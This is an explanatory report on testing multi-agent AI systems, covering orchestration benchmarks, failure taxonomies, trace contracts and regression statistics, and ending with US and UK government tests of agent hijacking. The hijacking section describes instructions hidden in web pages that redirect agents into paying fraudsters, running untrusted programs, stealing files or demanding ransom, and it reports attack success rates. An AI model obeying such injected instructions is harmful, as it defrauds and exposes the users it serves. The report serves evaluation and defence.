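The base is 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high priority. The waiting bonus is 0.1 × (age of the task / average age − 1), but never less than zero, and the progress bonus is 0.5 times the completed share of the plan. A low-priority task that is half finished and has waited twice as long as average scores 1 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 1.35, so the compressor, with a score of 3, takes precedence.

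The waiting bonus is supposed to prevent low-priority tasks from waiting forever, but it is very weak at its default setting. An unstarted low-priority task overtakes a new medium-priority one only when it is more than 11 times as old as the average task. No task in a queue of n tasks can be more than n times as old as the average, so this never happens in a queue of 11 or fewer.

### What the test found

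In the second orchestrator, ReAct, a single model alternates between reasoning and calling agents, without planning ahead, until it considers the task complete. It can call several agents at once. Dhanyamraju and colleagues compared the two orchestrators, and also compared the Task Manager with a simple queue that handles events in order of arrival.

They measured precision, the share of the called agents that were in the answer key, and recall, the share of the agents in the key that the orchestrator called. Both measures ignore repeated calls, so in the asset-health scenario an orchestrator that never retries still achieves full recall, and the omission shows only in its final answer. A language model scored the answers by checking how many of the expected facts they contained, a measure the researchers call Expected Answer Completeness. It does not penalize false or irrelevant claims.

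The table gives average completeness in percent for the smallest and largest sets of agents.

| Type of scenario | DAG, under 10 agents | ReAct, under 10 agents | DAG, 200 agents | ReAct, 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: one to three agents needed | 91 | 96 | 36 | 54 |
| Parallel: four to eight agents, independent of each other | 95 | 92 | 52 | 52 |
| Complex: five to ten agents, some dependent on others | 87 | 74 | 73 | 82 |
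| Failure: incomplete or ambiguous replies | 94 | 98 | 32 | 59 |

Simple scenarios showed a much larger drop than complex ones. This may be because it is difficult to find the right one to three agents among 200 when similar agents are easy to confuse. Dhanyamraju and colleagues call this explanation plausible but unproven, because the scenarios differed with the number of registered agents. ReAct's score on complex tasks rose from 74% to 82%, which a larger choice of agents can hardly explain. A clearer test would run the same scenarios with 10, 80 and 200 agents registered, which would be fairly easy with simulated agents.

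Discovery also seems to explain much of the poor result in the failure scenarios. With 200 agents available, the DAG system called only 28% of the expected agents in these scenarios, and ReAct called 40%. The scenarios were meant to test recovery from an incomplete reply, but the orchestrators often did not contact the agent that would have given one.

ReAct looks better than the DAG system at the largest size, with 59% ± 27 against 32% ± 30 in the failure scenarios, but the margins of error are wide. They cover only the differences between scenarios, not how much the result of one scenario would vary from run to run. The DAG system generally called fewer unnecessary agents and wrote better requests, as 73% of its calls to expected agents at this size received a full answer, compared with 57% for ReAct. Completeness does not penalise superfluous material, so it may favour a system that contacts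 more agents and reports everything they return.

The Task Manager's benefits were clearer. With 200 agents, it cut the average wait for urgent events from 305 to 79 seconds in the DAG system and from 107 to 56 seconds in ReAct. Across all sizes, it cut waits by 14% to 75%. Merging related events raised average completeness from 35% to 56% in the DAG system and from 34% to 57% in ReAct. The DAG system's median was near 75%, well above its average, so merging seems to either work well or fail badly.

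Dhanyamraju and colleagues recommend ReAct as the default when the right agents are hard to find, which goes further than their evidence. They acknowledge that the two systems also differ in when they look for agents and how they recover from errors, so the results apply to these particular programs and not to planned or unplanned orchestration in general.

### When several agents do better than one

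SAP's test compares ways of coordinating agents, but does not examine whether a team of agents is better than a single one. Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied this question in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents whose results a program simply joined together, agents under a central orchestrator, agents that debated with each other, and a hybrid of the last two. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, and gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

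On average, teams did no better than single agents (a difference of −0.3%), but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, a central orchestrator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 81%, because one agent could read company filings while others searched the news or studied operations. In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, the success rate fell from 57% with a single agent to 17% with independent agents and 28% with central coordination. A single agent can craft a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The centrally coordinated team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third do the work.

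Errors compound along a chain of agents much as they do over the steps of a single run, unless something checks the intermediate results. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text that the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not ratios of error rates. The average failure rate was 53% for single agents, 63% for independent agents and 54% for centrally coordinated agents. In the statistical analysis, the amplification factor by itself had no clear effect on success.

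Central checks probably still help. An orchestrator that compares results before combining them can catch contradictions, and in this study agents under central coordination lost track of earlier information less often. But the comparison with independent agents favors central coordination, because the researchers barred the independent agents from voting or checking each other's work in any other way.

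Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb from their data that additional agents tend to make results worse once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This prediction was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on two sets of programming and command-line tasks. However, the interaction behind the rule is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark. There are also exceptions in both directions. On office tasks, a single agent solved 63% and debating agents solved 66%. On the command-line tasks, a single agent solved only 34%, but adding a central orchestrator reduced this to 28%.

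The fixed budget also matters because each additional agent leaves less computing for the others. A company willing to pay for more computing might get better results from a team. It might also want separate agents even if they do not improve performance, so that it can give them separate permissions, as in the travel system.

### How teams of agents fail

A success rate does not show what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure, based on experts' close reading of 150 traces, and groups them into three categories. The first is faults in the system's design, such as agents ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps or losing the conversation history. The second is agents working at cross purposes, for example because one withholds information or fails to ask about an unclear request. The third is failures of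 checking, in which the system stops too early or approves a wrong result.

To test the categories, several people independently labelled the same traces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa is (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance), so if chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means the labellers agreed in 94% of cases. A language model then applied the same labels, with a kappa of 0.77 against the human experts, which made it possible to label 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks.

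The systems failed between 41% and 87% of their tasks, depending on the framework. Agents working at cross purposes caused about a third of the failures, and flaws in design and checking caused the rest. The rates are for models from 2025 or earlier, so these categories of failure are probably more useful today than the numbers. Clearer roles and additional checks improved the results but did not eliminate the failures.

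A common fault does not necessarily make a run fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models and found that incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones, while repeated steps hardly did. A developer who fixes the most common fault first might therefore make runs cheaper without making many more of them succeed.

The categories also omit failures that matter for a system like SAP's. Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace, while *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their own private data and work for different people or organisations. These agents have no shared conversation history to lose, but a team may never discover that one of its members has a needed ability, or its choice of agent may depend on how the request is worded. Neither failure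 has a counterpart among the 14, although discovery appears to be the main weakness of SAP's orchestrators when they choose from 200 agents.

### Do mock agents behave like real ones?

SAP's results are useful to other companies only if an orchestrator treats mock agents much the same way as real ones. Dhanyamraju and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. They used no production agents, live systems or real users, and state that their results do not establish "deployment readiness". They also note that mocks answer faster than real agents, which would reason over several steps and use tools, so the waiting times are useful only for comparing schedulers.

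Real agents sometimes give a wrong answer that looks right, which is probably a more serious difference from the mocks than speed. A mock may omit something or decline to answer, but it is instructed not to invent data. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and that language models used as judges disagree about what caused a failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting system whose later stages committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. SAP's mocks required the orchestrators to notice missing information but did little to test whether they could notice false information.

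Mock agents also take no real actions, so an orchestrator can repeat a request to one and just get another reply. If it repeats a request to a real payment agent because the first confirmation was slow to arrive, it may pay an invoice twice. An orchestrator that retries readily could therefore be dangerous in an accounts department, even though it would do well in SAP's test.

In other respects, the mocks may be harder to work with than real agents. A real agent could look up a machine from a vague description, whereas a mock declines a request that contains too few of the expected terms. SAP's published list of agents also contains near-duplicates. Two finance agents, "Intercompany" and "Reconciliation Agent Extended Intercompany Scope", have exactly the same description, as do two agents for risk analysis. The agent cards also list skills and example questions, which may distinguish them.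 If they do not, an orchestrator that picks the wrong one loses points and probably gets a refusal, even though a real agent with that description might have answered. Some of the low scores with 200 agents could therefore result from the answer key.

Several companies sell more detailed simulations. One of them, Patronus AI, builds replicas of websites and internal company systems and raised $50 million in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents*). The company describes its replicas as realistic, and one of its investors says that virtually every leading AI developer is a customer, but both have a financial interest in these claims.

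SAP could test how realistic its mocks are by sending the same requests to the mocks and to real agents in a protected copy of its systems. It would need to compare how often each answers fully, partially or wrongly, how often each declines, and how long each takes. Comparing overall failure rates would not be enough, because a mock that declines 5% of requests is a poor substitute for an agent that answers 5% of them wrongly. The orchestrator can detect a refusal and respond to it.

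The replies do not have to match perfectly if the simulation still leads to the right decisions. The orchestrator that does better with mock agents would also have to do better in production, in each type of scenario and by a similar margin. If merging events adds 20 points with mocks but only two with real agents, a company cannot use the simulation to decide whether merging is worth its cost. SAP would also have to collect failures from production and count how many the mocks can reproduce, since a simulation can rank two orchestrators correctly and still miss the most expensive errors.

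Only SAP can currently make this comparison, because the original workflows, the mocks' guidelines and the code contain confidential product information. Dhanyamraju and colleagues instead published the prompts, the scenario format and a few examples. Other researchers can use these to build a similar benchmark, perhaps in a shared setting such as the public testing arena of the UK's Scaling Trust programme, but they cannot check SAP's own numbers.

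## Contracts and recorded traces: testing a system that keeps changing

SAP's results apply to two orchestrators as they were on the day of the test. A company that adopted one of them would soon be running a different system, even if its own developers changed nothing.

The supplier can replace the model at any time. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, describes an agent that sends 93% of support tickets to the right department on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, because the supplier has quietly updated the model. Bhardwaj, an independent researcher, calls this the daily reality of engineering teams, though he cites no real case. Tools can change too. If an airline starts quoting fares without luggage, the travel system's search agent will recommend flights that are no longer the cheapest.

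An agent also changes as it accumulates notes from earlier trips, so its thousandth run differs from its first. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* warns that agents which learn from their own traces can acquire wrong or contradictory lessons, and that nobody has settled who should check them. Users change too, as when families planning summer holidays replace business travellers. New agents may also join the system, such as a car-hire agent that sends its bills to the payment agent and uses up part of the same £500.

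### Combinations of versions

Many of these changes are new versions of a component. If a company has ten agents and three versions of each may be in use, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of just under $2 per run for their benchmarks. At that price, trying each combination once would cost more than $100,000.

Software testers usually settle for covering every pair of versions. They use a covering array, which *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) defines as a set of tests that includes all combinations of values for any λ parameters. Here the parameters are the agents, the values are their versions, and λ is 2. Ten agents with three versions each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of versions, for a total of 405. Each test covers one combination per pair, or 45 in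 all, so at least nine tests are needed. A standard construction uses 15. Programs such as ACTS and PICT generate covering arrays automatically.

Updates require even fewer tests. A new version of one agent creates 27 new pairs, because each of the nine other agents has three versions, and three tests cover them all.

Covering pairs of versions can miss failures that need three particular versions at once. Suppose the new search agent leaves out the currency of a price, the new booking agent assumes that a missing currency means euros, and the new payment agent no longer compares the charge with the original quote. An old version of any one of the three would prevent the wrong charge. Ten agents have 3,240 combinations of three versions, and 15 tests can cover at most 1,800 of them. A single run of each test will also usually miss a fault that appears only one time in ten. The method also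 doesn't address changes in memory or in users.

A long series of successful runs can still leave parts of the system unused. For example, a hundred trips that each cost under £500 never trigger the request for approval. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) models a system as a graph of agents and tools, with links for permitted tools, forbidden tools and delegation, and measures how many of these links the tests exercise. It argues that success rates are a poor substitute for this measure, especially as a system changes.

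### Recording messages and actions

Developers can also write down conditions that every run must meet, regardless of version, and have a program check them. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes a testing method built on this idea.

In their model, the state of a system at any step has four parts:

- the memory that all agents share
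- each agent's own context, such as its role, conversation and notes
- the orchestrator's records, such as its place in the plan and the number of retries
- the outside world, such as the airline's database.

An agent then sends a message, calls a tool, reads or writes memory, delegates work or ends the run. The result depends partly on chance and leads to the next state. For every step, the system stores who acted and in what role, the action, the result, links to the supporting evidence and the outcome of each check. It keeps only a filtered version of the state, with identifiers and redacted details, to protect sensitive data.

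The checks are either step contracts, which apply to a single record (for instance, whether this agent may use this tool), or trace contracts, which apply to the whole run up to that point. Paduraru and colleagues suggest general templates that developers adapt to their own systems. One requires a verification shortly before any action with outside effects, and another limits each agent to the services it needs.

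A third template requires progress. Developers define a measure of the remaining work, such as the total number of unresolved subtasks, pending approvals and active retries. This total must fall at least once in every w steps unless the run ends. Two agents that keep passing a request back and forth would soon break the rule. A system that keeps discovering legitimate new subtasks might also break it, so developers have to choose w carefully.

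### A contract for the payment agent

In the travel system, the payment agent could have the following contract. It may charge an amount a for a reservation r only if:

- the airline or hotel has confirmed r at exactly this amount
- the agent has not already tried to charge for r, unless the card service has confirmed that the attempt failed
- S + a ≤ max(£500, A), where S is the total already charged for the trip and A is the highest total the traveller has approved (zero if none).

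The table applies this contract to a short trace.

| Step | Who acts | What happens | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search agent | Finds a flight for £280 and a hotel for £210 | Does not apply |
| 2 | Booking agent | Reserves the flight, which the airline confirms at £280 | Does not apply |
| 3 | Payment agent | Proposes to charge £280 for the flight | Holds: £280 is below £500 |
| 4 | Booking agent | Reserves the hotel, which has raised its price and confirms £245 | Does not apply |
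| 5 | Payment agent | Proposes to charge £245 for the hotel | Broken: the total would be £525 without approval |
| 6 | Traveller | Approves a total of £525 | Does not apply |
| 7 | Payment agent | Charges £245, but the card service does not reply | Holds: she has approved £525 |
| 8 | Payment agent | Proposes to charge £245 again | Broken: the outcome of the last attempt is unknown |

Both charges are below £500, so a step contract that compares each charge with the limit would pass step 5. The trace contract adds the charges up and identifies the step where the run first broke the rule. The cause may lie earlier, and here it was the hotel's new price at step 4.

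A check that runs after the trip can record an overcharge but not prevent it. Paduraru and colleagues therefore place a governance check between the model's proposal of an action and its execution. The check can allow, rewrite or block the action. At step 5, it would turn the charge into a request for approval. At step 8, it would block the charge, and the agent should then query the card service for the outcome of the previous charge. To do this reliably, the check has to keep its own record of S. If it took the total from the payment agent's messages, an agent that had miscounted could still overspend.

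### Searching for failures and replaying them

A contract reveals a fault only if a run triggers it, so the framework also searches for conditions that break contracts. The search can reword the request, delay a service, corrupt a field in a reply, reorder search results or insert an untrusted note into memory. Each disturbance has a cost:

cost = c₁ × tokens changed + c₂ × faults triggered + c₃ × size of the change to a reply

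Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes, and developers choose the weights c₁, c₂ and c₃. The search looks for the disturbance with the lowest weighted total that breaks a trace contract without exceeding a fixed budget. If each changed token adds 0.01 to the total and a timeout adds 1, changing 40 tokens in a request gives a total of 0.4, and adding a timeout raises it to 1.4. A budget of 1 would allow the token changes or the timeout, but not both. The budget keeps the search realistic, because almost any system breaks if enough goes wrong at once. But a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the system is safe within the budget.

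For one type of search, Paduraru and colleagues also penalise disturbances whose effects vary between replays. This makes the failures easier to reproduce, but it steers the search away from intermittent faults, which are common in agents.

Testers can also inject ordinary faults, such as timeouts, outdated data and incomplete replies. The system passes if it detects the fault within a set number of steps, responds within a further set number, and still meets its contracts at the end. The missing reply at step 7 would be a suitable fault to inject. Developers rarely write such tests. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a study which found that only 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover requirements such as security, performance or resilience, and most of those concern security.

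When a run breaks a contract, the framework saves the random seed, the tools' replies, the retrieved documents and the injected faults, so developers can replay the run after repairing the agent. Replay works well as long as the repaired agent makes the same calls. If it asks the hotel a new question, the recording contains no answer, and the tester needs a simulated or real hotel.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* describes a working version of part of this approach. That version also replaces the model's replies with prepared ones, which makes tests repeatable but means they check the scaffold, not the model. The paper's case studies report faster diagnosis and better test coverage, but it leaves measuring effectiveness and savings to future work.

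Paduraru and colleagues define the method and the metrics but report no experiments, and they name a prototype as the next step. Their work does not yet show how many faults the search would find, or how often the governance check would block a legitimate payment.

### How many runs a regression test needs

One of the proposed metrics is the regression rate, the share of tasks that the old version passed and the new version fails. The rate is hard to interpret for a system whose results vary between runs. If every task succeeds 90% of the time and each version attempts it once, an unchanged system will have a regression rate of about 10%.

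A sounder test compares success rates over many runs. Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall from 90% to 85%. The outcome of one run has variance p(1 − p), so with n independent runs of each version, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of

√([0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15] / n)

At 5% significance, the test raises an alarm if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens in 5% of comparisons between equally good versions. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. This gives

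n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15] / 0.05² ≈ 680

The developer therefore needs about 680 runs of each version. With 100 runs of each, the chance of detecting the fall would be about 19%. Bhardwaj tests only for declines, which reduces the number of runs needed to about 540 per version. The size of the fall affects that number much more than the choice of test does.

| Fall in the success rate | Runs needed of each version |
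|---|---|
| 93% to 71%, as in Bhardwaj's example | about 45 |
| 90% to 80% | about 200 |
| 90% to 85% | about 680 |
| 90% to 89% | about 14,700 |

These numbers apply to a random mix of tasks. Fewer runs are enough if both versions attempt the same tasks equally often, because tasks that always succeed or always fail then add no random variation.

The cost depends mainly on the agent. Yao and colleagues paid $0.61 per run for τ-bench's shop tasks in 2024, and at that rate two sets of 680 runs would cost about $830. Bhardwaj assumes $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent with a leading model, which would bring the total to between $6,800 and $20,400. His own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about 3 cents each.

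Developers can halve the cost by reusing the old version's results if the tasks and tools have not changed. Even so, a company that updates its system every week would need about 35,000 new runs a year, costing $177,000 to $530,000 on Bhardwaj's assumption. Testing each of the 15 combinations of versions this thoroughly would take 10,200 runs per update. It makes more sense to run each combination a few times, which is enough to find versions that clearly don't work together, and to keep the large test for the combination most customers will use.

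Frequent updates can also hide a gradual decline. If each of five updates lowers the success rate by one percentage point, a test of 680 runs will probably miss every drop, even though together they add up to the five-point fall the test was designed to detect. Developers should therefore also compare each new version with an older one that they have tested thoroughly.

Bhardwaj suggests several ways to test agents with fewer runs. One is to allow a third verdict, "inconclusive", besides pass and fail. If an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time, 45 successes in 50 runs are inconclusive, because the true rate could plausibly be as low as 79%, whereas 180 successes in 200 are just enough to pass. Another is sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient. If the developer already knows that the old version's success rate is 90%, detecting a fall to 85% takes about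 250 runs of the new version if the number of runs is fixed in advance, but 120 to 160 on average with sequential testing. In his experiments, with five models and three scenarios, sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78%. A reduction of that size is plausible when a new version is clearly good or clearly bad, though he was evaluating his own software.

He also condenses each trace into a few numbers, a "behavioral fingerprint", and compares these between versions. In his tests, this comparison had 86% statistical power where pass-or-fail results had none. But it detects any change in behavior, whether or not the agent got worse, so an agent that found a quicker route to the same result could also be flagged.

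### Which agent caused the failure?

A regression test can show that a system has become worse, but not which of its agents is responsible. In *MAS-Gate*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to identify the responsible agent by scoring each agent's contribution to a run, based on whether its output makes the correct answer more or less likely.

A language model first receives the task and the output of the earlier agents on which this agent depends. It calculates how probable the correct answer is, expressed as J, the average logarithm of the probability per token. It then repeats the calculation with the agent's own output added. The agent's utility is

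U = tanh((J after − J before) / |J₀|)

where J₀ is the value for the task alone, and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

An error does more damage if other agents build on it. For each agent that directly receives the output, a second model estimates the probability R that the receiving agent's output follows from it. G measures how many later agents could be affected in turn, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum of R × (1 + G) over all receiving agents is the strength K, and the overall impact is

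I = U × (1 + K)

Suppose J₀ is −2.0 and an agent's output lowers J from −1.5 to −1.9. The output's utility is tanh(−0.2), or about −0.20. If one agent receives the output, with R = 0.8 and G = 0.5, then K is 1.2 and the impact is about −0.43. In a failed run, the steps with the most negative impact are the main suspected causes.

Lin and colleagues asked five language models to find the error in a failed run, with and without a ranked list of suspects. Without the list, the models still received the full trace and the correct answer. One test used 184 runs from the Who&When benchmark, in which people had marked the decisive wrong step. The other used 137 runs from the AEGIS benchmark, whose creators had deliberately introduced an error into one agent's work.

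On Who&When, the list helped four of the five models pick the right step. The largest gain was from 21% to 27%, or ten more runs, while the strongest model fell from 41% to 40%. On AEGIS, all five got better at picking the right agent, but four of them by only one or two runs. Even with the list, the models picked the wrong step in most Who&When runs, and the best of them picked the right agent in only 54% of AEGIS runs.

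A further comparison tested whether the ranking itself was useful. Out of 184 runs, one model found the right step in 62 without a list, in 64 with eight randomly chosen steps, in 65 with MAS-Gate's eight steps in random order, and in 69 with the same steps in ranked order. The ranking probably helps a little, but a difference of seven runs between the ranked list and no list is weak evidence. About two thirds of the runs had no more than ten steps, so a list of eight hardly narrowed the search in those runs.

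The scores seem more useful for training. Lin and colleagues used them to train an orchestrator that correctly answered 69.5% of questions on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. An orchestrator rewarded only for correct final answers during training got 64.5% right.

The main limitation of this method for locating faults is that it requires the correct answer. Testers have one for a benchmark task, but an operator handling a customer's complaint usually does not. The score can also miss harm that doesn't affect the answer. For example, sending the traveller's passport number to the wrong hotel does not make the correct itinerary any less likely, so the method might not flag the agent responsible. A contract on personal data would directly identify the step where the number was sent.

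### Failures that nobody foresaw

That contract would exist only if somebody had thought to write it, which is the usual objection to contracts. The framework of Paduraru and colleagues partly addresses this by counting task failures separately from contract failures. If the travel system books a hotel in Lisbon, Ohio, it may satisfy every payment rule, but the run still counts as a failed task. Developers can then write a contract for this kind of mistake and, as Bhardwaj points out, check stored traces for earlier cases without paying for new runs.

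This answer is convincing for tests where somebody knows the correct outcome. It is weaker in operation, where the traveller may not discover the mistake until she looks for her hotel. It fails if a run achieves its goal and breaks no contract but still does harm, for example by sending the passport number to a wrong hotel as well as the right one.

Developers can narrow this gap by writing contracts as permissions instead of prohibitions. For example, a rule that passport numbers may go only to a hotel with a confirmed reservation excludes every other recipient, including those nobody anticipated. The template that limits each agent to necessary services works this way. But permissions do not prevent an agent from using a permitted action badly, for instance by paying the correct price for a room without the cot the family needs.

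The search for counterexamples doesn't solve this problem either, because it only looks for new ways to break existing contracts. People have to find missing contracts by studying records of agents in use, such as those from a shop that Anthropic had an AI agent run.

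## The US government's agent hijacking tests and its standards initiative

Unforeseen failures become more likely when an attacker is looking for them. The travel system's search agent reads hotel pages, and a fraudster could hide an instruction in one telling the agent to pay him instead of the hotel. Making an agent follow malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads is called agent hijacking. In January 2025, a US government institute published tests it had run with its British counterpart to measure how often this works. It has since moved from testing agents to writing standards for them.

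The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. It began as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a turn away from "safety". By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. An executive order had required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It was called CAISI when it did most of the work described here.

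### The user's task and the attacker's task

An agent's model usually receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text that its tools return as one input. Nothing reliably separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, and attackers exploit this to hijack agents. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes hijacking as the latest form of an old problem in computer security.

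The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank, each with its own tools. In every scenario, the agent is working on a legitimate task from its user when it encounters data containing a hidden instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

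Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* explains that the benchmark also measures how well agents complete their legitimate tasks. Without this measure, an agent that does nothing would look perfectly secure, just as one did well on τ-bench's airline tasks.

Staff at the U.S. AI Safety Institute spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo. They added hidden tasks with more serious consequences: running a program from an untrusted address, sending a user's data in bulk to a stranger, and emailing a fraudulent link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied with all three kinds. They published their version as *AgentDojo-Inspect*, and the original now includes most of their bug fixes.

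### Attacks adapted to the model

The tested agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models in AgentDojo's own results. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

Staff of the two institutes then developed new attacks for this model. They used a random selection of the user tasks in the office workspace to develop the attacks and measured success on the rest, so an attack couldn't score well merely because it suited the tasks it was developed on. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

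The two measurements used the same model and differed only in the attacks. Developers can train a new model to resist attacks that are already public, but attackers respond by looking for others. A test with a fixed set of attacks measures the success of the best attack in that set. A better one may exist, so the result is a lower limit on what a determined attacker can achieve. The 81% is also a lower limit, because a third team with more time might have done better.

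This makes hijacking awkward to include in regression tests. A developer can rerun a fixed set of attacks after every update, but the results become less informative as models learn to resist those attacks. Adapting the attacks to each new version takes specialists, whose time costs far more than the runs. A reasonable compromise would be to run the fixed set after every update and pay for new attacks when the model changes.

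### Repeated attempts

NIST also looked separately at five hidden tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

The operator needs the agent to withstand every attempt because an attacker needs only one success, and pass@k measures the attacker's chance of at least one success in k attempts. An attack that works 3% of the time has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts.

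If every attack had succeeded 57% of the time, each would almost certainly have worked at least once in 25 attempts. The average success rate after 25 attempts rose only to 80%, so some attacks must have worked nearly every time while others rarely or never did. Even 25 failures in a row don't prove that an agent is safe from an attack, since they are still consistent with a success rate of about 11% per attempt. Repeated attempts can also take very little effort, because a fraudster who hides an instruction on one hotel page gets a new attempt whenever somebody's AI travel agent reads it.

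The average also combines harmless results with very harmful ones. Attempts at bulk data theft succeeded comparatively rarely but would do great damage. Attempts to make the agent run a malicious program often succeeded, which can give an attacker access to the rest of the user's computer. An operator deciding what an agent may do needs the success rate for each kind of harm.

### What happened with newer models

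These figures are for a model from 2024. About a year after the tests, CAISI helped analyse a public competition hosted by Gray Swan, an AI security company. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants hijacked every model at least once.

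The competition shows that none of the models was immune, but it doesn't show that they were as vulnerable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been to the adapted attacks. Attempts averaged about 19,000 per model, and with that many, even a model that failed only once in 6,400 attempts would have a 95% chance of failing at least once.

The differences between models are more useful to an operator. Some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always the more resistant ones, so a high score for completing tasks does not show that a model is secure. Attacks that beat a resistant model also tended to work on less resistant models, but attacks that beat the less resistant models did not tend to work on the resistant one. A tester who can develop attacks against only one model should probably choose the most resistant one and then try the attacks that work on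 the rest.

Some families of attacks worked across many models and scenarios, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. A company that runs each of its agents on a different model may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

### From tests to standards

CAISI cited its hijacking research in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January. It asked companies and security researchers about three sources of risk: attacks through data, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and models that pursue the wrong goal even though nobody has tampered with them. It also asked how operators can undo an agent's unwanted actions and update agents safely, and which threats are specific to systems with several agents. CAISI named nine questions that respondents with little time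 should answer first, but these did not include the ones on updates and multi-agent systems, which are both central to an orchestration platform.

On 17 February, CAISI launched a wider programme with NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme has three pillars, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out in more detail:

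- industry-led standards, for which NIST looks for gaps, writes voluntary guidelines and takes part in international standards bodies
- open protocols that let agents from different suppliers work together, with money from the National Science Foundation for the security of open-source projects
- research on agent security and identity, including security tests that help buyers compare products.

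Besides improving security, the initiative is meant to speed up the adoption of agents and secure "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

Slightly earlier, on 30 January, CAISI had released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, for people who run automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the guide's three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton researchers submitted their findings on agent reliability in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

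Better benchmarks would help with many of the faults found in τ-bench and similar tests, but the hijacking results show how much a fixed test can miss. CAISI accepts that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose and expects to write guides for other kinds of evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), a July 2026 guide from an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out both adversarial testing and the special problems of testing agents. For the latter, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, among other documents.

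In July 2026, NIST also opened AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testbed that tests models on data NIST withholds from their developers. This reduces the risk that a model has already seen the test during training (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). Kapoor and colleagues had found a similar problem in agents that looked up published answers. Participation is voluntary, and the testbed does not yet cover agents because it starts with image analysis, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Withholding test data would suit hijacking tests well, because developers cannot train a model to resist attacks they have never seen.

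### Ten tenets for agent identity

Another line of work assumes that some attacks will succeed. NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked how a company should identify its agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper also covered how to issue and revoke an agent's credentials, meaning the passwords, keys or digital passes that give it access to other systems. The paper drew more than 600 responses.

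NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, describes bad habits its staff had come across. Many people give an agent their own password. A bank then can't tell whether the customer or her agent made a payment, and the agent can do everything she can. Developers also give agents keys that stay valid for a long time and give access to far more than the agent needs. Anyone who finds such a key, perhaps in a settings file or a log, can use it.

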